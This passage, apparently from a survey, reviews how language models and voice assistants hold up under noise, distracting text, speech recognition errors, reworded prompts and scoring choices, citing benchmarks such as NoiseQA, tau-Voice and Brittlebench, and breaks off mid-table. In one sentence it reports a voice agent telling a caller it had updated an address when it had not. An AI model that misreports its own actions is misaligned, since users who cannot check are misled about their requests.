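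### Reasoning models in 2025 and 2026

Models that reason at length before answering are more robust to distractors, but they still lose accuracy. *DAGGER* (2026) tested models on Bengali school problems with irrelevant facts added. Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters, a small model that doesn't reason at length, fell from 53.7% to 13.0% on one set of problems. Reasoning models lost between 14.2 and 19.9 percentage points and used about five times as many tokens as models that don't reason at length. The most harmful facts gave a quantity for a person or thing the question didn't ask about.

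Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, added longer texts to several kinds of task. The texts were random documents, unrelated chat histories, or passages that a language model had written to resemble the question without helping to answer it. The results for AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, the set of difficult science questions, were as follows, in percent:

| Model and test | Nothing added | Random document | Random chat | Similar text |
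|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, AIME | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPQA | 84.4 | 72.0 | 72.0 | 69.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b, AIME | 93.0 | 86.7 | 85.4 | 90.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA | 78.2 | 75.3 | 65.9 | 73.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME | 76.0 | 69.8 | 69.3 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 81.6 | 76.5 | 76.7 | 76.3 |

AIME has only 30 problems, so a six-point loss is about two problems. Gemini's 12-point loss on GPQA is harder to dismiss because a random document has no apparent connection to the question.

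The losses were much larger when the model had to find the answer in documents. On one such test, adding similar text lowered Gemini's score from 84.0 to 33.0. Lee and colleagues removed added texts that helped with the answer, but Jia and Liang's workers had also removed sentences that contradicted it. If some of the added passages gave a conflicting answer, a model could reasonably have given that answer instead.

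The study's headline figure, a drop of up to 80%, is misleading. It comes from a small DeepSeek model and uses the harmonic mean of eleven scores, which a single very low score can sharply reduce. This model's score on one tool-use test fell from 10.2 to 0.8. With an ordinary average, its overall score falls by about 45%.

Two studies from November 2026 found that small open models can ignore much irrelevant text when the task is clear. In *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026) surrounded a target problem with others of the same kind, then repeated the target question and told the model to answer only that one. Five models with 4 to 14 billion parameters performed well with moderate numbers of extra mathematics problems, but less well when the extra problems shared the target's topic and required a different operation.

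In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), models had to draw a four-step conclusion from a list of rules. Most remained stable with 32 irrelevant rules added, and several, including Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20b, made no mistakes even with 128. The accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 fell to 65% with 64, so training a model to reason does not guarantee that it will ignore irrelevant rules.

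No one appears to have published results on distracting clauses for the leading models of late 2026. In GSM-NoOp, the accuracy loss shrank from 63 points for Phi-3-mini to 15 for o1-preview. It is probably smaller still for today's best models, at least on school mathematics. Improvement is less certain on long documents that contain a near match to the question, where Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model in 2025, still lost most of its accuracy on some tests.

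## Dialogue systems and spoken input

Most of the tests described so far scored a system's output for a single text. A dialogue assistant also has to keep track of what the user said earlier, so misreading one word can cause errors in later turns. If the user speaks instead of typing, the assistant must first recognize the words, which introduces errors that typing does not.

### From sound to action

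A conventional task-oriented assistant works in stages. Ivry, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Voice Agents under Acoustic Stress*, give the example of a user who says "send a package to fifteen Oak Street" while noise makes "fifteen" sound like "fifty". The error would pass through the stages like this:

1. Speech recognition turns the sound into text: "send a package to fifty Oak Street".
2. Intent classification matches the request to one of a fixed list of purposes. It correctly chooses "send a package", because the number makes no difference to the purpose.
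3. Slot labelling picks out the details that the task needs, known as slots. It correctly finds the address, which is now 50 Oak Street.
4. State tracking stores the address. If the user later asks to send a second package to the same place, the assistant will use number 50 again.
5. The assistant places the order and replies. "Your package is on its way" sounds fine to the user, while a reply that repeats the address would give the user a chance to object.

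A misspelled word usually looks wrong, but a speech recogniser normally outputs correctly spelled words, so the spelling doesn't reveal a misheard word. If the recogniser mishears a delivery address, the package can go to the wrong house even when every later stage works correctly. The spoken reply can also introduce errors. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice assistants, one speech synthesiser left the K out of the flight number SK915 in three consecutive turns.

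The usual measure of speech recognition is the word error rate,

WER = (S + D + I) / N,

where S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words and N is the number of words the speaker said. The request above has seven words and one substitution, so its WER is 1/7, or 14%. It would also be 14% if the recogniser had missed only the word "a", which would have done no harm.

### Spoken, typed and translated questions

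Ravichander, Dalmia and colleagues (2021), in *NoiseQA*, compared errors from speech recognition, typing and machine translation on the same 1,190 SQuAD questions. They left the passages unchanged and made a synthetic and a more natural version of each kind of error:

- For speech, a program read the questions aloud, or three people did, and Google's speech recogniser transcribed the recordings.
- For typing, a program put a neighbouring key into about a quarter of the words, or three people retyped the questions without seeing what they typed.
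- For translation, a program translated the questions into German and back, or Google Translate turned professional German translations into English.

These are the F1 scores of three of the four systems tested:

| Questions | BiDAF | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.96 | 84.66 | 84.42 |
| Speech, synthetic | 66.39 | 77.02 | 81.38 |
| Speech, natural | 57.64 | 67.13 | 73.61 |
| Typing, synthetic | 57.78 | 73.64 | 76.97 |
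| Typing, natural | 68.33 | 81.84 | 83.37 |
| Translation, synthetic | 68.01 | 79.08 | 80.93 |
| Translation, natural | 66.90 | 79.98 | 82.13 |

Typing errors did the most damage when the errors were synthetic but the least when they were natural. Speech recognition errors did by far the most damage among the natural errors. A developer who relied on the synthetic versions would therefore have worked on the wrong problem. The ranking changed mainly because the amount of noise did. The typing program corrupted far more words than the human typists (a word error rate of 24% compared with 7%), while the synthetic voice was easier to recognise than the human ones (17% compared with 31%).

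Missing punctuation caused part of the loss on speech. Speech recognisers usually leave out punctuation, and BERT had been trained on questions that end in a question mark. Restoring the mark raised its F1 on human speech by 6.5 points, more than a third of what it had lost. The remaining loss is about 0.36 points for each percentage point of WER, almost the same as for human typing (0.38). This rough calculation suggests that human speech lowered F1 more than typing did mainly because it produced more wrong words, rather than because each wrong word did more harm.

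The researchers also read 50 questions that BERT answered correctly only in their original form. In 14% of them, the transcript differed from the original only in punctuation. Another 28% had become meaningless, and others had gained or lost a name. One question about the Panthers, an American football team, became a question about "Santa's defense players". If a transcript no longer makes sense, the perturbation did not preserve meaning and the speech recogniser is at fault, though the user still gets a wrong answer.

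BERT's F1 on human speech was 67.1 with Google's speech recogniser but 43.6 with Kaldi, an open-source recogniser that puts a placeholder where it doesn't know a word. Scores also varied considerably between four speakers with Indian, Russian and Scottish accents who read the same 100 questions.

German is relatively easy to translate, but BERT's score fell to 71.0 when the questions were translated from Thai. Some translations from Hindi swapped subject and object. For example, a question about which market the Grainger Market had replaced became one about which market had replaced it.

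### Intents and details

All the systems in *NoiseQA* date from 2019 or earlier, and so does the BERT model that Sengupta, Krone and Mansour (2021), in *On the Robustness of Intent Classification and Slot Labeling*, fine-tuned for dialogue. For the request "Play a song by Bob Dylan", the model should output the intent "PlayMusic" and label "Bob Dylan" as the artist. They tested it on ATIS, a collection of questions about flights, and SNIPS, a collection of commands to a voice assistant. The alterations were ones that the researchers, who worked at Amazon, had seen in real traffic. The table gives accuracy for intents and F1 for slots:

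| Alteration | Example | ATIS, intents | ATIS, slots | SNIPS, intents | SNIPS, slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | book a flight from San Jose to NYC | 97.9 | 94.5 | 98.3 | 97.0 |
| Misspelling | book a flite from San Jose to NYC | 97.4 | 86.5 | 98.7 | 91.2 |
| Abbreviation | book a flight from San Jose 2 NYC | 85.5 | 78.0 | 97.6 | 88.1 |
| Synonym | reserve a flight from San Jose to NYC | 76.8 | 91.0 | 98.5 | 96.3 |
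| Paraphrase | can you book me a flight from San Jose to NYC | 77.8 | 89.8 | 98.5 | 94.9 |
| Capitals | BOOK A FLIGHT FROM SAN JOSE TO NYC | 72.2 | 22.7 | 23.3 | 5.0 |

Misspellings hardly affected intent recognition, because several words in a request usually indicate the same purpose, but they did make slot filling less accurate, since the model has to label each detail correctly. Testing only intent recognition therefore underestimates the effect of typing errors on a booking. Even the slot scores may be too high, because most of the misspellings were in the surrounding words rather than in the names and dates.

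Performance dropped sharply on fully capitalised text because BERT's tokenizer broke the words into pieces as small as single letters. Synonyms lowered performance only on ATIS. Most of its training examples with "plane" ask about types of aircraft, so replacing "flight" with "plane" changed the model's answer.

*Robustness Testing of Language Understanding in Task-Oriented Dialog* (Liu, Takanobu and colleagues, 2020) tests language understanding on dialogues altered with paraphrases, hesitations and speech errors. The dialogues come from MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations about travel and restaurants in Cambridge. A BERT model's F1 on intents and details together was 93.4 on the original text, 88.5 on paraphrases, 86.0 with hesitations and 82.4 after a synthetic voice had read the text to a speech recogniser. The recogniser turned "leicester" into "lester" and "for 3 people" into "free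 people".

The speech test was scored leniently. If the transcript contained "lester", then "lester" became the correct answer, and the researchers dropped any detail too distorted to find. The score of 82.4 therefore measures how well the model handles a faulty transcript, and the share of users whose request the assistant understood correctly would be lower.

Repeated words, false starts and "um" did fairly little damage. Most of the loss came from self-corrections such as "I want to go to Liverpool, sorry I mean Cambridge". Without them, BERT's score rose from 86.0 to 91.1. Unlike other hesitations, a self-correction contains a wrong answer of the right type, much like the distracting sentences that misled the SQuAD systems.

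Liu and colleagues also collected 240 spoken requests from people who chose their own words. BERT scored 65.2 on these, far below its score on any of the artificial tests. Unfamiliar wording contributed to 44% of the errors, so speech was not the only cause.

### Intent classification with open-weight models

Developers can now give a general language model a list of intents and ask it to choose one, without training it on the task. Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, tried this with 41 open-weight models of up to 9 billion parameters. Their robustness test used 500 commands from MASSIVE, a voice-assistant collection with 60 intents, and focused on the 28 models that got more than 30% of the unaltered commands right.

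Putting the text into lower case changed accuracy by 0.0 points in all 28 models. This suggests that the commands were already in lower case and the test left them unchanged, so the result doesn't contradict the earlier finding about capitals. Removing punctuation also had almost no effect. Swapping neighbouring words lowered accuracy by 2.2 points on average and 6.4 at most.

Typing errors had the largest and most variable effect, as these four models show. The last column is the difference between the two before it, and all figures are percentages or percentage points:

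| Model | Accuracy, no errors | Loss with typing errors | Accuracy with typing errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 71.8 | 11.7 | 60.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 64.2 | 6.9 | 57.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 62.4 | 1.3 | 61.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 51.8 | 25.9 | 25.9 |

Qwen2-7B-Instruct was the most accurate model on clean commands, but typing errors lowered its accuracy nine times as much as that of its close relative Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Ganesh and colleagues recommend the Qwen2.5 model for text with many typing errors, but the table shows that its robustness only made up for the Qwen2 model's lead on clean commands. On commands with errors, the two were one point apart, or about five commands, and the researchers generated the errors only once. The DeepSeek model's result is also hard to interpret because of a 20-token limit on replies. A smaller DeepSeek model scored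 zero because it used all 20 tokens on reasoning before it could answer.

### How errors accumulate

Suppose an assistant handles each turn correctly with probability p and errors in different turns are independent. It then gets through n turns without a mistake with probability pⁿ. For p = 0.95 and eight turns,

0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66,

so an assistant that is right 95% of the time makes at least one mistake in about a third of such conversations.

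Errors are unlikely to be independent, because a caller has the same accent, telephone and background noise throughout the call. For example, an assistant might get 99% of turns right for the 90% of callers with a clear line, and 59% right for the 10% with a bad line. Its average would be 95%, and about 83% of eight-turn calls would contain no mistake, compared with 66% if errors were independent. Among callers with a bad line, however, fewer than 2% would get through eight turns without a mistake.

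One mistake can also cause others, as when an assistant stores the wrong date and then quotes the wrong price. But users can correct mistakes they notice, so they may still complete the task. The 66% is therefore an estimate of the share of conversations without errors, not the share of tasks completed.

Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026), in *VAmoS Part Deux*, tested 14 voice systems on 100 simulated calls to an electricity company. The systems completed 56.3% of the calls with two requests, 34.9% of those with three and 23.8% of those with four. These rates are roughly what one would expect if each request succeeded independently 70% to 75% of the time. But the calls contained different requests, and only six of the 100 had two requests, so the decline may partly reflect harder tasks.

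### Voice assistants in 2026

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested voice systems from Google, OpenAI and xAI on 278 customer-service tasks, such as exchanging a product or changing a flight. A language model with a synthetic voice played the customer. A task counted as complete only if the company's database was in the right state at the end and the system had given the customer the required information. The systems completed 31% to 51% of tasks with clear American speech, and 26% to 38% with noise, varied accents and interruptions.

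GPT-5 completed 85% of the same tasks in writing, but most of its lead over the voice systems probably isn't due to the difficulty of understanding speech. GPT-5 can reason at length before it answers, which a voice system can't do without leaving the caller in silence. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason this way, completed 54% in writing, only slightly more than the best voice system did with clear speech.

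To separate the causes, the researchers added one difficulty at a time to the 114 retail tasks. The table gives the share of tasks completed, in percent:

| Condition | Google | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear speech | 45 | 71 | 48 |
| Noise | 40 | 67 | 46 |
| Varied accents | 44 | 60 | 30 |
| Interruptions, coughs and asides | 33 | 57 | 52 |
| All of these | 30 | 45 | 39 |

Noise alone did little harm to any of the systems. Accents severely affected xAI's system but had almost no effect on Google's. The accents were synthetic, so real speakers might give a different result. A difference of a few points is only a few tasks, which may be why xAI's system appears to improve when callers interrupt it.

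Mistakes at the start of a call were especially damaging because the agent had to confirm the caller's identity before it could do anything else. The systems often got names and email addresses wrong, even when the caller spelled them out, and the rest of the call then failed whatever the caller wanted. But logic errors were as common as transcription errors in a sample of 48 failures, most of which occurred under difficult conditions, with 16 of each. For example, one agent said it had updated an address when it had not.

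Meyer and colleagues tested newer systems, including Gemini 3.8 Live and OpenAI's GPT-Live 1, and found that the kind of background sound made a large difference. Together, the 14 systems completed 38.7% of calls without background sound, 41.4% with street noise, 27.4% with café chatter and 8.6% with a television on. Television did the most harm because it contains clear speech, and the agents answered the broadcast or stopped partway through their own replies. Some of this harm may be avoidable, since at least two systems ran without noise reduction.

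The simulated callers often failed to notice mistakes, and 54.2% of the 2,072 calls they considered successful had failed. A caller who hears "your payment is recorded" can't check whether the agent recorded the right amount. Customer satisfaction is therefore a poor measure of robustness in such systems, and users can't correct errors they don't know about.

### Asking instead of guessing

If noise covers the word "fifteen" completely, the request no longer contains the address, so the invariance condition doesn't apply and the agent should ask for the number. Ivry and colleagues propose a test of this kind, in which silence replaces the number. An agent would fail if it guessed the number, even correctly, or if it sent the package to the wrong address and later corrected the mistake. The researchers have published the method and a worked example, but no results.

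Asking the user a question helps only if the agent understands the reply. *τ-Elicitation* (Ray and Barres, 2026) tested whether voice agents could collect exact details such as names, addresses and dates. A text agent completed all 200 tasks, while four voice systems scored between 0.14 and 0.41 on a strict measure of success. When the voice agents checked a detail they had wrong, they corrected it only 24% to 37% of the time. Instructing the agents to ask for spellings and read the result back raised scores by 14 to 31 points but made calls 21 to 28 seconds longer.

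*Ask, Don't Guess* (2026) describes a program that asks speakers to repeat only the passages it has probably transcribed incorrectly. This removed 23% of the word errors in transcripts of meetings recorded with distant microphones. However, the replies were synthetic, and people in a real meeting might not put up with the interruptions.

### Tool-using agents and unclear users

Typed requests can also be unclear. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) gives the examples "Book train, 2" and "I want to res", the second of which was sent before it was finished. People who write such messages may also change the subject or lose patience.

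Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentNoiseBench*, measured the effect on agents that carry out tasks with software tools. A language model rewrote users' messages to make them vague, contradictory or cluttered, or to make them drift off the topic, but had to keep each task solvable. These are the success rates of four models on customer-service tasks, in percent, with the last column showing what happened when the tools returned faulty or incomplete results instead:

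| Model | Unaltered | Unclear users | Faulty tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 81 | 72 | 61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 73 | 65 | 57 |
| o3 | 70 | 68 | 57 |
| GPT-4.1 | 56 | 50 | 30 |

The researchers tuned the rewriting model's instructions to reduce a strong agent's performance as much as possible, so ordinary users would probably cause smaller losses. They also used only a quarter of the available tasks, which makes differences of two or three points unreliable. Even so, faulty tool results lowered success much more than unclear user messages did for all four models. An agent can ask a user what a vague message means, but it may have no sign that a plausible database result is wrong.

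## Reworded instructions and the choice of score

A benchmark question reaches a language model inside a prompt template, which testers can change without changing the question. If the score then changes, a published result partly reflects the choice of template. Researchers call this effect prompt sensitivity, and they disagree about how much of it comes from the models and how much from the way testers score the answers.

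### Colons, capitals and synonyms

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the layout of prompts. Their program took templates such as "Passage: ... Answer: ..." and varied the capitals, the punctuation after each label, the spacing and the numbering of options. They ran 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with one or five solved examples in each prompt, and measured the spread, or the difference in accuracy between the best and worst formats.

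With ten random formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 points. The 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 had a maximum spread of 76 points. GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56, but that was after a search through 320 formats, and testing more formats can widen the spread but not narrow it.

On one task, the model had to sort passages into four types of stereotype. Replacing the colons after "passage" and "answer" with spaces raised its accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Guessing at random among four categories would normally give about 25%, so the first format probably pushed the model towards a wrong label rather than making it guess.

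Layout also affected comparisons between models. In a comparison of the 13-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, when one model led by at least two points with one format, the other led by at least two points with a different format about 14% of the time. A format that suited one model often did not suit another, so testers can't solve the problem by agreeing on a single good format.

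Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, reworded the instructions instead. GPT-3.5 wrote the paraphrases and people removed the faulty ones, which left about 240 instructions for each of ten simple language tasks and 175 for each of fifteen harder ones. The main experiment covered 16 open models, with a smaller one for four OpenAI models. Some tiny edits had very large effects, as these accuracies show, in percent:

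| Model | Edit to the instruction | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XL | "a word that excludes the letter" → "lacks the letter" | 19 | 81 |
| Flan-T5-large | The same edit | 54 | 12 |
| GPT-3.5 | "Create a word" → "Create a term" | 81 | 42 |
| GPT-3.5 | Quotation marks around two words whose lengths it must compare | 4 | 70 |

The researchers chose these examples because the differences were large. The letter task also has only 26 possible letters, and its accuracies match whole numbers of correct answers out of 26 (5 and 21 for Flan-T5-XL). Three more correct answers would therefore raise a score by over eleven points, though chance is unlikely to explain a jump from 5 to 21.

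On one of the harder tasks, the model T0pp ranked first of eleven with one instruction and ninth with another. In 15 of the 25 tasks, Mizrahi and colleagues found two instructions under which most pairs of models ranked in opposite orders. Chance could produce some of these reversals, because 175 instructions form 15,225 pairs and each instruction was tried on only 100 questions. Their test of all the instructions together is better evidence, and it found significant differences in 21 of the 25 tasks.

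### The objection about scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of this sensitivity comes from crude scoring. Testers often score multiple-choice questions by comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible answers and counting the most probable one as its choice, without reading a reply. But if the template asks for a reply such as "I have chosen option B", the model may be about to write "I", and the probabilities of the option letters at that point may be a poor guide to which option it would pick.

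Scoring by matching words can also penalize correct answers. If the reference answer is "50 years" and the model writes "Fifty years", the F1 score is only 0.5. A template that happens to encourage digits would therefore raise the model's score without making its answers more correct.

Both earlier studies used scoring methods open to this objection. Sclar and colleagues compared option probabilities or checked whether the reply began with the expected answer, and Mizrahi and colleagues required an exact match on the harder tasks. Sclar's results depended on the method. A single change of format moved accuracy by at least five points in 24% of cases when the reply had to begin with the right answer, but in only 11% when the researchers compared probabilities.

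To test the objection, Hua and colleagues gave seven models questions from six benchmarks in 12 templates and had another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judge whether each reply matched the reference answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates when scored by option probabilities, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When the judge scored the replies, the standard deviation was 0.005 and the average accuracy was 90%. For a chat version of Llama 2, switching to the judge reduced the standard deviation from 0.141 to 0.018 and raised average accuracy from 37% to 56%, so the objection applies to older models too.

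The judge also made rankings more stable. The following table gives the average rank correlation between templates, where 1 means that two templates put the models in the same order:

| Benchmark | Option probabilities, four open models | Judge, same four models | Judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

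The last column overstates how stable the rankings are. Adding three stronger commercial models raises the correlation if they lead with every template, even if the order of the other four changes. On GPQA, the order of the four open models still changed a good deal.

A scoring program that recognises equivalent expressions can do as well as a judge. Hua and colleagues tried both on a set of competition mathematics problems, and the rank correlation was 0.96 with each.

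Their check with human readers supports the judge but weakens the broader conclusion that models are insensitive to templates. For each benchmark, three students marked one model's replies to 50 questions. Gemma 2 was either right with all 12 templates or wrong with all 12 on 86% of the ARC questions, but on only 52% of the GPQA questions. On the other 24 GPQA questions, whether it was right depended on the template, even though people rather than a scoring program marked the replies.

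The GPQA figure is compatible with each template changing fairly few results. If each of the twelve templates had an independent 5% chance of changing a question's result, only 54% of the questions would have the same result under all twelve. Average accuracy can still stay almost constant, as it did with paraphrased questions.

Given the human check, Hua and colleagues' case is strong for average scores but weaker for individual answers. Their objection also matters less to a company whose software reads the model's replies by a fixed rule, because a correct answer in the wrong format is still a failure for that company.

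### Brittlebench

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models with a wider range of changes. It applied 15 perturbations to six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, ARC and GPQA. Word-level changes were typing errors, extra spaces, split or merged words, and the removal of common words such as "of". Padding put five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the prompt. Other changes paraphrased the question or added context, such as a persona or an emotional appeal.

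The researchers used GPT-5 to check 2,400 questions altered by the riskiest word-level changes, and it flagged only five as having lost something essential. In one kind of failure, a split broke up the phrase "greater than". Three people labelled a smaller sample, and their labels matched GPT-5's in 94% of cases.

For each kind of change, this table gives the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, from the most harmful perturbation:

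| Model | Accuracy, unaltered (%) | Word-level | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3, 32 billion | 81.5 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 66.4 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 43.5 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Extra spaces lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score the most. Typing errors lowered it by 4.3 points, compared with 9.3 for GPT-5. The program gave each word a 50% chance of a typing error, a far higher rate than most people's. Neither GPT-5 nor Claude Opus 4.5 is a leading model as of late 2026.

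Reporting the worst change makes the word-level column look worse than the others, because it is the worst of six changes while the others are the worst of three. When all the changes of each kind are averaged, GPT-5 lost almost as much from paraphrases (5.0 points) as from word-level changes (5.5). Claude still shows a clear difference, with average losses of 0.1 points from paraphrases and 3.2 from word-level changes.

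Every perturbation except padding lowered GPT-5's score by at least 3.5 points. This included adding spaces around punctuation, which lowered Claude's score by 0.2 points and no open model's by more than 1.1. Such a uniform loss may come from something those runs had in common rather than from the individual changes. GPT-5's loss from paraphrase is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 12.4 points, because it varied so much between benchmarks.

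A single perturbation changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. This comparison excluded the commercial models. Many of the changes were small, since swapping two neighbouring models counts as a change but lowers the rank correlation only to 0.94. Quotation marks and line breaks had a larger effect, with average correlations of 0.67 and 0.63 when the prompt contained no solved examples. Romanou and colleagues did not report how often the ranking would change if they reran the unaltered questions.

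They also tested whether Claude Opus 4.5 is more robust when it reasons in writing before answering. Across typing errors, missing common words and extra spaces, its accuracy fell by an average of 2.79 points without written reasoning and 2.38 with it. Reasoning raised accuracy by about a point on both the original and the altered questions, so it did little for robustness. GPT-5 graded the reasoning and gave slightly lower marks when the questions were altered, so the alterations evidently affected the reasoning as well as the answers.

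### Does the objection apply to Brittlebench?

Romanou and colleagues told the models to reason freely and then put a letter inside an answer tag. A program read only that letter, so the score did not use option probabilities. The instruction was the same for every version of a question, so the wording of the reply should matter much less than in the older studies.

However, a model that omits the tag presumably gets no credit for a correct answer. This seems to have happened often with the weakest model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, whose accuracy fell to 10.7% when the prompt contained a few solved examples and quotation marks around the text. Random guessing would have scored more than 20%, so many of the model's replies probably contained no letter that the program could read.

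Claude's losses may include some of these cases too. In the main results, the three changes used in the reasoning experiment each lowered its score by 4.3 to 6.5 points. In the reasoning experiment itself, which left out questions whose answers the program could not extract, the average loss was under three points. But that experiment also pooled all the questions, which gave the large benchmarks more weight, so the difference is only weak evidence.

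The objection is strongest for the tests in which models write out longer answers. In Brittlebench, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 scored 65% on the unaltered GSM8K problems and 20% with padding. Faghih and colleagues measured 94% for a Qwen 3 model of the same size on the original problems. A difference of almost 30 points is hard to explain unless the Brittlebench run failed to count many correct answers or used a much less suitable prompt, and padding may have made either problem worse.

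The programming test has a different flaw. Word-level changes cut Llama 3.3's score from 47.6% to 1.8% because the model copied split words into its programs, such as "numbe r" for "number". A space inside a name changes what code means, so these perturbations were not harmless.

### Splitting the variance

A drop in accuracy does not show how many individual results changed, so Romanou and colleagues split the variation in a model's results into a part due to the questions and a part due to the versions of each question.

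Score each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let pᵢ be the share of versions of question i that the model answers correctly, and p the share of all answers that are correct. The total variance of such scores is p(1 − p). The item part measures how much questions differ from each other, and the prompt part measures how much the versions of one question differ:

V_item = average of (pᵢ − p)²

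V_prompt = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

Since the average of pᵢ is p, multiplying out gives V_item = (average of pᵢ²) − p² and V_prompt = p − (average of pᵢ²). Adding them cancels the average of pᵢ² and leaves p − p², which is the total. Brittleness is V_prompt's share of the total, V_prompt / (V_item + V_prompt).

Suppose a model answers three questions in four versions each:

| Question | Correct versions | pᵢ | (pᵢ − p)² | pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) |
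|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| B | 2 of 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| C | 0 of 4 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Average | 6 of 12 | 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.083 |

The total variance is 0.167 + 0.083 = 0.25, and brittleness is 0.083 / 0.25, or one third. All of the brittleness comes from question B, the only question whose result depends on the version.

In Brittlebench, the prompt part made up roughly half of the variance for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones. This share can be high even when few answers change. If a model answers 98 of 100 questions correctly in every version and the other two correctly in half of the versions, its accuracy is 99%, but its brittleness is 0.005 / 0.0099, or 51%. A nearly perfect model can have a high brittleness score because there are few questions it always gets wrong.

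The score also includes any variation that would have occurred without a perturbation. Suppose a model guesses between two answers and is right half the time, whatever the wording. If it answers four versions once each, it will usually get some right and some wrong. On average pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) will be 0.19, all of which will be counted as an effect of the wording. Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, so they describe the prompt part as an upper bound on the effect of the perturbations. Running every version several times would separate the two causes but would take several times as much computation.

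They made Claude's output nearly repeatable by setting it to choose the most probable token at each step. Repeat runs would still be a useful check, because Cho and colleagues recorded failures even on unchanged inputs.

### Average, worst case and consistency

The twelve answers in the example can produce very different scores. Suppose the four versions are the original, a misspelled one, a paraphrase and one with padding. Suppose also that the model gets question B right only in the original and the padded version, and gives the same wrong answer to question C every time.

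| Score | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original | 67% |
| Average accuracy over all versions | 50% |
| Average drop from the original to the other versions | 22 points |
| Accuracy on the worst version | 33% |
| Questions right in every version | 33% |
| Questions with the same answer in every version | 67% |

Average accuracy estimates how well a model will do for users who phrase things in many ways, if the test versions resemble what those users write. It can't show whether the same users get wrong answers each time. Measuring consistency detects answers that change, but a model still gets full consistency credit for question C.

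Worst-case accuracy can be calculated in two ways. One applies each perturbation to the whole test, as the losses in Brittlebench do, and takes the lowest accuracy. The other counts a question as correct only if the system answers every version of it correctly, which is stricter because different questions may fail on different versions. In a test of two questions, if the system misses one only when it is misspelled and the other only when it is paraphrased, the lowest accuracy on any version is 50%, but the stricter score is zero. Both scores tend to fall as testers add versions, so a worst-case result is hard to interpret without the number of versions tested.

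*ProSA* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures how often two versions of one question have different results. For question B, four of the six pairs have one right and one wrong answer, which gives a score of 0.67. The average over the three questions is 0.22. For right-or-wrong answers and n versions, this score equals V_prompt multiplied by 2n / (n − 1), so it contains the same information as the prompt part of the variance. Its advantage is that it is not divided by the total, so a nearly perfect model gets a score close to zero.

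With this measure, Zhuo and colleagues tested eight open models on 12 prompts per question. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters was the most stable, but Qwen 1.5 models of very different sizes were about equally sensitive. Adding solved examples to the prompt made the Qwen models more stable, and the first example helped most.

Which score is appropriate depends on who controls the prompt. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend the maximum over all templates for a developer who will build one fixed template into a product, as long as the developer checks the winning template on new questions. For judging a model in general, they recommend the average. They also define a combined score,

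combined = maximum × (1 − (maximum − average)),

for products in which a model must do well at its best and also tolerate other wordings. On a rhyming task, the 7-billion-parameter Falcon model had a maximum of 0.74 and an average of 0.17, so its combined score is 0.74 × 0.43, or 0.32. A developer with the right template would find it one of the best models for the task, while a user who wrote their own instruction would probably find it useless.

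### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026), from Google, reports the strictest of these tests on current models. It collects 136 families of four simple prompts, such as counting the mugs in a picture or editing a string of letters. Each family has an original and three variants that rename things, reorder clauses or alter the picture. The test measures whether a model that can do a simple task does it every time. It does not measure invariance, because the variants can have different answers from the original.

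The researchers ran each prompt six times. If c of the six answers are right, the chance that four answers drawn from the six are all right is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. A family's score is this number multiplied across its four prompts. If a model gets 23 of the 24 answers right, three prompts score 1 and the fourth scores 5/15, so the family's score is only 33%. These are the results for seven of the 18 models, in percent:

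| Model | Right on one try | One prompt right four times | All four prompts right four times |
|---|---|---|---|
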